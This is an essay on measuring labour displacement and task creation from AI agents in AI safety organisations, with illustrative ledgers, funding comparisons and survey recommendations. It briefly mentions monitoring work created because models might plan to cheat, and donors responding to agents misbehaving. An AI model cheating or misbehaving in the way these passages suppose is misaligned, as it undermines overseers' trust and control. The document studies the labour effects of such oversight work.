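No one has a complete budget for the field, so researchers can instead make comparisons where funding is the same on both sides. Tasks within one organisation share a budget, so if only funding were growing, hours on all of them should grow at about the same rate. AI should slow the growth in hours on the tasks it can do.

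| Hours a year (illustrative) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks more exposed to AI, such as writing experiment code | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |
| Tasks less exposed, such as choosing research questions | 10,000 | 16,000 | +60% |

If funding growth alone would have raised hours on both groups of tasks by 60 per cent, the exposed tasks would have taken 16,000 hours. They took 4,000 fewer, and that difference is an estimate of displacement.

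AI also affects the less exposed tasks, which weakens the comparison. When AI makes code faster to write, a team runs more experiments and must choose more questions and judge more results. If this extra work accounts for 2,000 of the 16,000 hours, funding alone raised the work by 40 per cent, and the shortfall is 2,000 hours instead of 4,000. The comparison therefore tends to overstate displacement. Grants for particular projects can bias it in either direction, since a grant for engineering raises coding hours and one for policy work does not.

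To limit these problems, the analyst should rate each task's exposure before looking at the hours, and check that the two groups of tasks grew at similar rates before AI agents arrived. Most safety organisations have no time records from that period, so few could make this check.

New tasks need different treatment because they had no hours at the start. The task list records which older task each new one most resembles, and this can help show whether AI or extra funding is behind the new tasks. If AI is creating them, they should cluster around work that AI now does, as judging an agent's conduct clusters around coding. If extra money is only letting organisations attempt more, they should be spread more evenly. This test needs a few dozen new tasks to be informative, and a strict base list may not yield that many.

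### Comparing safety staff with other researchers

Chan and colleagues propose comparing safety teams with other teams to see whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work. The same data could help separate the effects of AI from those of funding, because both groups get the same tools at about the same time, while their budgets may grow at different rates.

Suppose a company doubles its safety budget and raises the budget for training new models by 20 per cent. If the share of time spent writing code falls from 40 to 25 per cent among both safety staff and the staff who train new models, the extra safety money is an unlikely cause. If it falls only among safety staff, the cause is specific to them. The new money may have paid for policy staff, or AI may do safety coding unusually well.

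The comparison is much weaker for reinstatement. Some of the most plausible new tasks, such as watching for signs that a model plans to cheat, exist because other researchers have built more capable models. These tasks would appear among safety staff and hardly at all in the comparison group, just as they would if a safety grant had created them. Subtracting one group from the other removes only what the two have in common, so it would not separate AI's effect on these tasks from the effect of funding.

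People also move between the groups. In a comparison between teams, Anthropic's transfer of product engineers in August 2026 would have appeared as a change in tasks on one or both sides, even if what AI could do had not changed. Tracking individuals would identify the transfers. Even then, the comparison is most useful for checking an estimate of displacement made within one organisation, and it provides little evidence about task creation.

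### Funding that changed for reasons unrelated to AI

Economists often separate two possible causes by looking for an event that changed only one of them. The FTX Future Fund, a charity linked to a cryptocurrency exchange, started in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. It closed in November when the exchange went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to progress in AI, and many recipients of its later grants had to return them. An analyst could compare organisations that lost this money with similar ones that never received any to see how a cut in funding alone changes the mix of tasks.

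OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, but both groups of organisations experienced that, so the comparison still works. However, AI could do little safety research at the time, so the result would show how money affected tasks in 2022 and 2023, not how money and AI agents interact now. Former grantees also competed with organisations outside the fund's list for the remaining donors, so those organisations were affected too.

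The drop in grants from the Long-Term Future Fund is more recent and has attracted less notice. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, worth about $5 million to $6 million, but its public records show only 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025. It was changing leadership and closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. AI agents were already in wide use by then, which makes the period more relevant than 2022. But the grants were small, many went to individuals, and applicants could seek funding elsewhere.

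According to the chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, problems with the process in its 2026 round meant that some applications evaluators had recommended never received money. Those applicants resemble the successful ones in quality but may differ in subject. The fund later set up an advisory panel for grants whose overall benefit is disputed, which suggests that contested policy work was affected most.

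All of these cases are small. Suppose an analyst finds ten organisations that lost funding, and the share of time they spend on new tasks has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The margin of error on their average is about 9 points either way, which is too wide for the analyst to detect most plausible effects. Records of how researchers spent their time in 2022 are also scarce.

Such a study would be most useful for testing whether funding changes all tasks in proportion, as the comparison inside one organisation assumes. That assumption would be more credible if organisations that lost a quarter of their budget cut every kind of work by about a quarter. If they instead kept their researchers and cancelled the newest projects first, new tasks depend more on funding than old ones do, and part of what looks like reinstatement in a boom is a scale effect.

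### When progress in AI brings the money

All these methods try to remove the effect of funding, but progress in AI may be the reason for the funding. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work says that transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts expected, citing rapid gains in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents and AI companies' revenue growth. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicts billions of dollars of new money for AI safety, some of it from employees of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth grows with the company.

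Holding funding fixed can hide task creation when AI progress itself brings in the funding. Suppose donors see agents misbehave and pay for 20 people to judge agents' conduct, work that nobody did before. Hours on the new task rise exactly in step with the budget. A statistical model that includes both funding and AI progress would attribute the whole increase to funding, even though neither the task nor the grant would have existed without the agents. Statisticians call this controlling for a consequence of the cause being studied.

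Acemoglu and Restrepo's method does not separate changes in tasks from growth in funding either. Their productivity effect includes output growth that automation causes, and the decomposition does not measure how much, because it divides up a total without identifying what caused each part.

The evidence that AI drives safety funding is mixed. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's prominence has not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a record of donations linked to the effective altruism movement, calculated that giving for long-term risks was 13 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2022, even though AI improved greatly over that period.

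The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and about $64 million in 2026. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of the earlier rounds, but in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, joined him. Tallinn's part of the 2026 main round was $34.1 million, almost the same as the year before. He has also pledged $10 million to another new fund, so his total giving may have risen. Still, much of the field's growth in 2026 reflects the judgement of very few donors. They say AI progress persuaded them, but other donors saw the same progress and did not respond on a similar scale.

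It is better to separate whether a task is new from who paid for it than to remove funding altogether. A task that nobody did before the base date is new whoever paid for it, so its hours belong in the account. The analyst can then show how many of those hours depend on the larger budget. In the invented group of safety teams that grew from 200 to 400 full-time staff, reviewing agents' transcripts took 10 per cent of the time, or 72,000 hours a year. At the old size, the same 10 per cent would have been 36,000 hours.

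If AI progress caused none of the growth in funding, 36,000 hours are reinstatement and the other 36,000 are a scale effect. If it caused half of the growth, AI is responsible for 54,000 hours, and if it caused all of it, for the full 72,000. This range assumes that reviewing would have taken 10 per cent of the time without the extra money. If donors gave the money specifically for reviewing, the share in a smaller field might have been 2 per cent, which would lower the bottom of the range to 7,200 hours. The analyst can check what the money was for in the grant documents, which often state a purpose.

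Dates offer another check, because funding cannot have created a task that people were already doing before any funder paid for it, though it may have expanded the task. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) includes a table of 323 dated events in 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, with details that include amounts of money. The table could show which directions were active before large grants arrived and where to look for the first dated evidence of a task. However, a research direction is far broader than a task, and researchers often begin work before they apply for a grant, then describe it as new in the application.

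## Combining the measures into one account

Once an organisation has counted its staff, recorded their time, traced its relabelled jobs and worked out how its budget grew, it can combine the results in one ledger. The ledger starts with the number of staff at the base date, adds or subtracts people for each cause of change, and must end with the current number.

### A ledger for one organisation

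Suppose an AI safety organisation grows from 50 to 80 FTEs in two years. Multiplying each task's average share of working time by the number of FTEs gives the first and third columns of figures below.

| Task (illustrative, in FTEs) | Base date | If the same work had grown with the budget | Two years later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 20 | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Running and analysing experiments | 10 | 15 | 8 | −7 |
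| Design and theory | 12 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Writing and meetings | 8 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Reviewing AI agents' output | 0 | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Designing agent monitoring | 0 | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Relabelled staff | – | – | 5 | left out |
| Total | 50 | 75 | 80 | |

The analyst first removes the five relabelled staff, who came from another department and do the same work as before, leaving 75 people. The pay of those five also has to come out of the budget.

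The next step is to estimate how many people the organisation would have needed if its old work had grown without changing. Its budget, excluding the five, rose by 50 per cent, and the cost per person did not change. If the mix of tasks and the share of the budget spent on people had also stayed the same, the organisation would employ 75 people, 30 of them writing code.

In fact only 10 FTEs go on writing code and 8 on running experiments. These are 20 and 7 fewer than expected, so displacement is 27. Reviewing agents' output and designing ways to monitor them take 27 FTEs that nobody spent on such work at the base date, so reinstatement is also 27. The ledger reads:

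50 at the base date + 25 from budget growth + 5 relabelled − 27 displaced + 27 reinstated = 80.

The organisation has grown by 60 per cent, and changes in tasks account for none of that growth. Yet 36 per cent of its 75 people now do work that did not exist two years earlier.

Coding and running experiments took 30 FTEs at the base date and take 18 now, so 12 of the 27 displaced FTEs are existing work that disappeared. The other 15 are posts that a larger budget would have created if AI had not taken over the work, so a displacement of 27 does not mean that 27 people lost their jobs. The figure of 12 does not depend on any estimate of budget growth.

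Acemoglu and Restrepo ran a useful check of this kind on their American figures. They calculated how much the productivity of workers and machines would have had to change to explain the labour shares of industries without any change in tasks. The required change was several times larger than the productivity growth that occurred. An analyst can run the same check on the ledger. Budget changes alone would explain the fall in coding from 20 FTEs to 10 only if the budget had halved, but it rose by half.

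### Testing the ledger

The reviewing entry is the easiest to get wrong because the base list may have counted ordinary code review as coding. If 12 of the 20 reviewing FTEs are ordinary code review, that work doesn't meet the tests for a new task and belongs under coding. Coding then takes 22 FTEs instead of 10, which is 8 below the expected 30. Displacement and reinstatement both fall to 15, so the net change is still zero.

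This correction goes slightly too far because it puts writing code and reviewing it in the same row. Suppose old project records show that 4 of the original 20 coding FTEs went to review. With budget growth alone, writing code would now take 24 FTEs and reviewing it 6, but the actual figures are 10 and 12. Displacement is therefore 14 FTEs in writing code and 7 in running experiments, or 21 in total. The gains are 15 FTEs of new work and 6 FTEs of code review beyond what budget growth explains. The task list would label the gain in review "expanded". When the two tasks shared a row, the growth in review hid 6 FTEs of displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates are lower bounds for the same reason.

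The budget figure is the other weak point. If the budget actually grew by 80 per cent, the old work would need 90 people, displacement would rise to 42, reinstatement would stay at 27, and the net change would be −15.

The extra displacement is doubtful, though. Six of the 42 FTEs are in design, theory, writing and meetings, where there is no sign that AI took over any work. Both of those rows are exactly one sixth below their expected size. AI is unlikely to affect unrelated tasks in the same proportion, so the even shortfall suggests that the organisation spent the additional money on something other than staff, such as computing for larger experiments. The budget figure could also include grants for later years.

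The table adds three more tests. In the first, the analyst forgets to subtract the relabelled staff's pay from the budget, so the budget appears to have grown by 60 per cent. In the second, the cost per person rose by 10 per cent, so the same budget would have paid for fewer people. In the third, much of the new money was for engineering, so growth alone would have produced 34 FTEs of coding, 17 of experiments, 14 of design and theory, and 10 of writing and meetings.

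| Illustrative, in FTEs | Old work would need | Displacement | New or expanded work | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ledger | 75 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 reviewers moved back to coding | 75 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Code review separated at both dates | 75 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Money mainly for engineering | 75 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Relabelled staff's pay left in the budget | 80 | 32 | 27 | −5 |
| Budget grew by 80% | 90 | 42 | 27 | −15 |
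| Cost per person rose by 10% | 68 | 23 | 30 | +7 |

The net change is the 75 people the organisation has minus the number the old work would need. Putting hours in the wrong row changes neither number, so misclassified tasks and wrong assumptions about how growth would have been spread affect only the gross figures. Errors in the budget, the cost per person or the number of relabelled staff change both the net and at least one gross figure.

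The organisation's financial accounts can be used to check the net change. Since headcount depends on the budget, the labour share and the cost per person, the net change is the change in the labour share expressed in people. If the organisation spent 80 per cent of its money on staff at the base date, a net change of zero means that it still does, and a net change of −15 means that the share has fallen to 67 per cent. A finance department could check which is right in an afternoon, without any time records.

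### Random errors add to the gross figures

Misclassification errors that cancel out in a total can still distort measures of change. Economists found this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly American survey behind the unemployment rate. They compare the same people's answers in two months to count how many moved into or out of work. If interviewers mistakenly record one employed person as unemployed and one unemployed person as employed in one of those months, the unemployment rate stays correct, but the comparison shows two people changing status when neither did.

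*Measuring labor force flows* (1985), an article in the US Labor Department's *Monthly Labor Review*, explains that coding errors, missing answers and inconsistent replies affect these flows much more than the totals, and that the consensus was that the survey overstated movement. Poterba and Summers (1984) concluded in *Adjusting the Gross Change Data* that conventional measures could overstate movement into and out of the labor force by several hundred percent.

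According to *How bad is occupational coding error?*, uncorrected coding errors also lead researchers to overestimate the frequency of occupational changes by about 90 per cent. Measuring the changes by the tasks in each occupation only reduces the overestimate to 75 per cent, even though a clerk who picks the wrong occupation often picks one with similar tasks.

The ledger has the same weakness, though its errors should be smaller because it compares groups rather than individuals. Suppose nothing has changed in four tasks, and the survey measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 FTEs. Some tasks will appear to have shrunk and others to have grown. Counting apparent gains as zero, the average apparent loss is 0.8 FTEs per task. Across the four tasks, the ledger would show, on average, about 3 FTEs of displacement and about 3 FTEs of expanded work, though neither happened.

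With errors of that size, a ledger with a row for each of the more than sixty tasks on Epoch AI's list would be mostly noise, because an organisation of 75 people would average little more than one FTE per row. Coders should use the detailed list to decide which tasks are new, then group the tasks into about ten rows for the ledger. They should keep two tasks separate when AI probably reduces the time spent on one and increases the time spent on the other, as with writing code and reviewing it.

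An organisation can estimate the error in its displacement figures by giving staff the same time survey in two ordinary weeks, three or four weeks apart, and calculating a ledger between them. Little can have changed in that time, so most of the apparent displacement is error. If the repeat survey shows 4 FTEs of displacement, a two-year figure of 27 is real, but a figure of 5 might be error.

### What each cause leaves in the data

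When an organisation lacks one of the ledger's inputs, an analyst can still check the remaining inputs for the pattern each cause should produce.

| What happened | Headcount | Job postings | Time use | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls, or grows less than the budget | The duty becomes rarer, often late | Hours on the task fall, and no colleague or contractor takes them over | Falls |
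| Reinstatement | Rises, or grows more than the budget | A duty appears that matches nothing on the base list | Hours appear on a task that had none | Rises |
| Funding growth | Rises | More vacancies with the same duties | Hours rise on every task, and shares stay about the same | Stable, unless the money goes to computing |
| Relabelling | Team rises, wider organisation does not | New titles with old duties | Each person's week is unchanged, but the team's average shifts | Stable, or rises slightly as pay arrives without computing costs |

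Displacement is easiest to see in headcount when a job consists mostly of one task. Autor and colleagues cite American telephone operators, whose work AT&T mechanised city by city between 1920 and 1940. Operator employment fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade after a city mechanised. A safety researcher's job includes many more tasks, so a comparable loss of coding work could leave every researcher employed.

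The labour share works best when losses and gains occur in different places. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that labour's share of value added in American agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn machines spread. In the industrial sector, where new factory and clerical jobs were appearing, it rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Within the illustrative organisation, the losses and gains cancel out in the labour share. Once the relabelled staff are excluded, the headcount looks like the result of ordinary funding growth, so only the time records show the change.

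Displacement and a grant for larger experiments both lower the labour share. Time records can distinguish them, because hours spent on old tasks stay about the same if the organisation has only bought more computing. For AI companies, Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing the computing that staff use for their own agents with the computing that serves customers. Both grow as a company grows. If internal use grows faster, automation is a more likely explanation than expansion, although a surge or slump in sales would distort the comparison.

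Relabelling can look like displacement in average shares of time. If 20 of a team's 50 people write code and relabelling adds five colleagues who write none, coding falls from 40 to 36 per cent of the team's time, although everyone works as before. The analyst therefore has to remove the relabelled staff before calculating anything else.

Relabelled work can look like reinstatement in job postings, so telling them apart requires comparing the duties. Pay is a weaker clue. New work tends to pay a premium, whereas a relabelled job should pay about what it did before, but AI companies are also raising pay to compete for the same researchers, and a company may raise someone's salary when it changes their title.

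Reinstatement and funding growth are the hardest pair to separate, because money can create new work. Autor and colleagues examined the construction of American manufacturing plants during the Second World War and found that, in some instances, a surge in demand explained where, when and in which sector new work emerged. Similarly, a safety organisation with a large new grant may create a monitoring specialism that a smaller organisation would never have attempted. The duties, hours and date of first appearance would be the same whether the cause was reinstatement or funding, so the ledger should show the budget-dependent hours beside its reinstatement figure.

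### The least data worth collecting

Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to need more effort to track time allocation than to track headcount, the capital share of spending or the distribution of computing. The three easier measures give the net change, so an organisation that collects only these will know whether it has more or less human work than its budget would predict, but not whether AI is taking over tasks.

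Chan and colleagues also recommend surveying staff regularly but do not say how often. Time surveys can run every six months, on the same schedule as updates to the task list. Money and staff totals change more slowly and can follow the accounting year, provided that one survey falls close to the date of the accounts.

| Who collects | Minimum data | How often | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
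| Organisation | Hours by task from a frozen list, including stopped tasks and contractors' hours | Every six months | Displacement and reinstatement |
| | FTEs by role, with hires, departures, transfers and renamed posts | Every six months | Relabelling |
| | Spending on staff, on computing for agents, on other computing and on everything else | Yearly | Budget growth and the net change |
| Funder | Purpose, amount and years covered, for each grant | When awarding it | Which tasks the money was meant to expand |
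| | Each grantee's total budget, staff spending and FTEs | Yearly | The net change across grantees |
| Outside researcher | Full text of job postings | Monthly | First dates of new duties |
| | Names and roles on team pages | Every six months | Joiners, leavers and new titles |
| | Public accounts, where they exist | Yearly | A rough net change for some organisations |

A 20-minute survey takes an organisation of 75 only about 50 hours of staff time a year, but the questions need careful wording. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has a question worth copying, on what share of the work people do with Claude would not have happened otherwise. It defines this as work that nobody would have done, which excludes work that a colleague would have picked up.

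The survey's answer options are less suitable. They come in bands of 20 percentage points, which is enough to show that AI use is spreading. But if a time survey used the same bands for a task's share of the week, one band would span 15 FTEs in an organisation of 75, as much as total displacement after correcting for code review. Respondents should enter hours instead.

A funder's main advantage is that it can send every grantee the same short form. It should ask for each grantee's total budget, because its own grant may be a small part of that budget. It should also divide each grant across the years the grant covers, and collect a final form from grantees that close, just as researchers who leave the field need a final questionnaire.

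Outside researchers can calculate the net change for organisations that publish accounts, but they cannot calculate the gross figures without people's cooperation. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties also develop surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use. That is probably more valuable than estimating totals from public sources, because the ledgers could not be added up if each company defined a task differently.

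Shared tools would also help with trust. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations run the surveys under a standard protocol. Researchers who study several organisations could then combine the hours and publish only the totals.

### Reporting ranges

A single figure for displacement would hide the choices behind it. For the illustrative organisation, the most important choices are how to classify the 12 code reviewers and which budget figure to accept. Each choice has two options and any combination is possible, so there are four ledgers.

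| Illustrative, in FTEs | All reviewing is new | 12 reviewers do old code review |
|---|---|---|
| Budget grew by 50% | 27 lost, 27 gained, net 0 | 15 lost, 15 gained, net 0 |
| Budget grew by 80% | 42 lost, 27 gained, net −15 | 30 lost, 15 gained, net −15 |

The organisation could report displacement of 15 to 42 FTEs and reinstatement of 15 to 27. It also needs to report a range for the net change, calculated ledger by ledger, which runs from −15 to zero. A reader without the table might subtract the extremes and get −27 to +12, which is too wide because the largest gain never occurs together with the smallest loss.

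These ranges come from the analyst's choices, so a larger survey would not narrow them. Sampling error needs a separate range. If only some staff answered, the analyst can draw the same number of responses at random from those received, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ledger. The middle 90 per cent of results from a thousand such draws shows how much the ledger depends on who happened to reply. The repeat survey covers the remaining problem, that people misremember their own weeks.

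The report should also give the base date, the boundary of AI safety work and the number of rows in the ledger, since all three affect the gross figures. It should mark the latest year's reinstatement figure as a minimum. If coders later find more new tasks, the organisation should publish a corrected ledger beside the original. An organisation without time records can still report its net change, but it should mark displacement and reinstatement as unknown, because readers may take blanks beside a net change of zero to mean zero as well.
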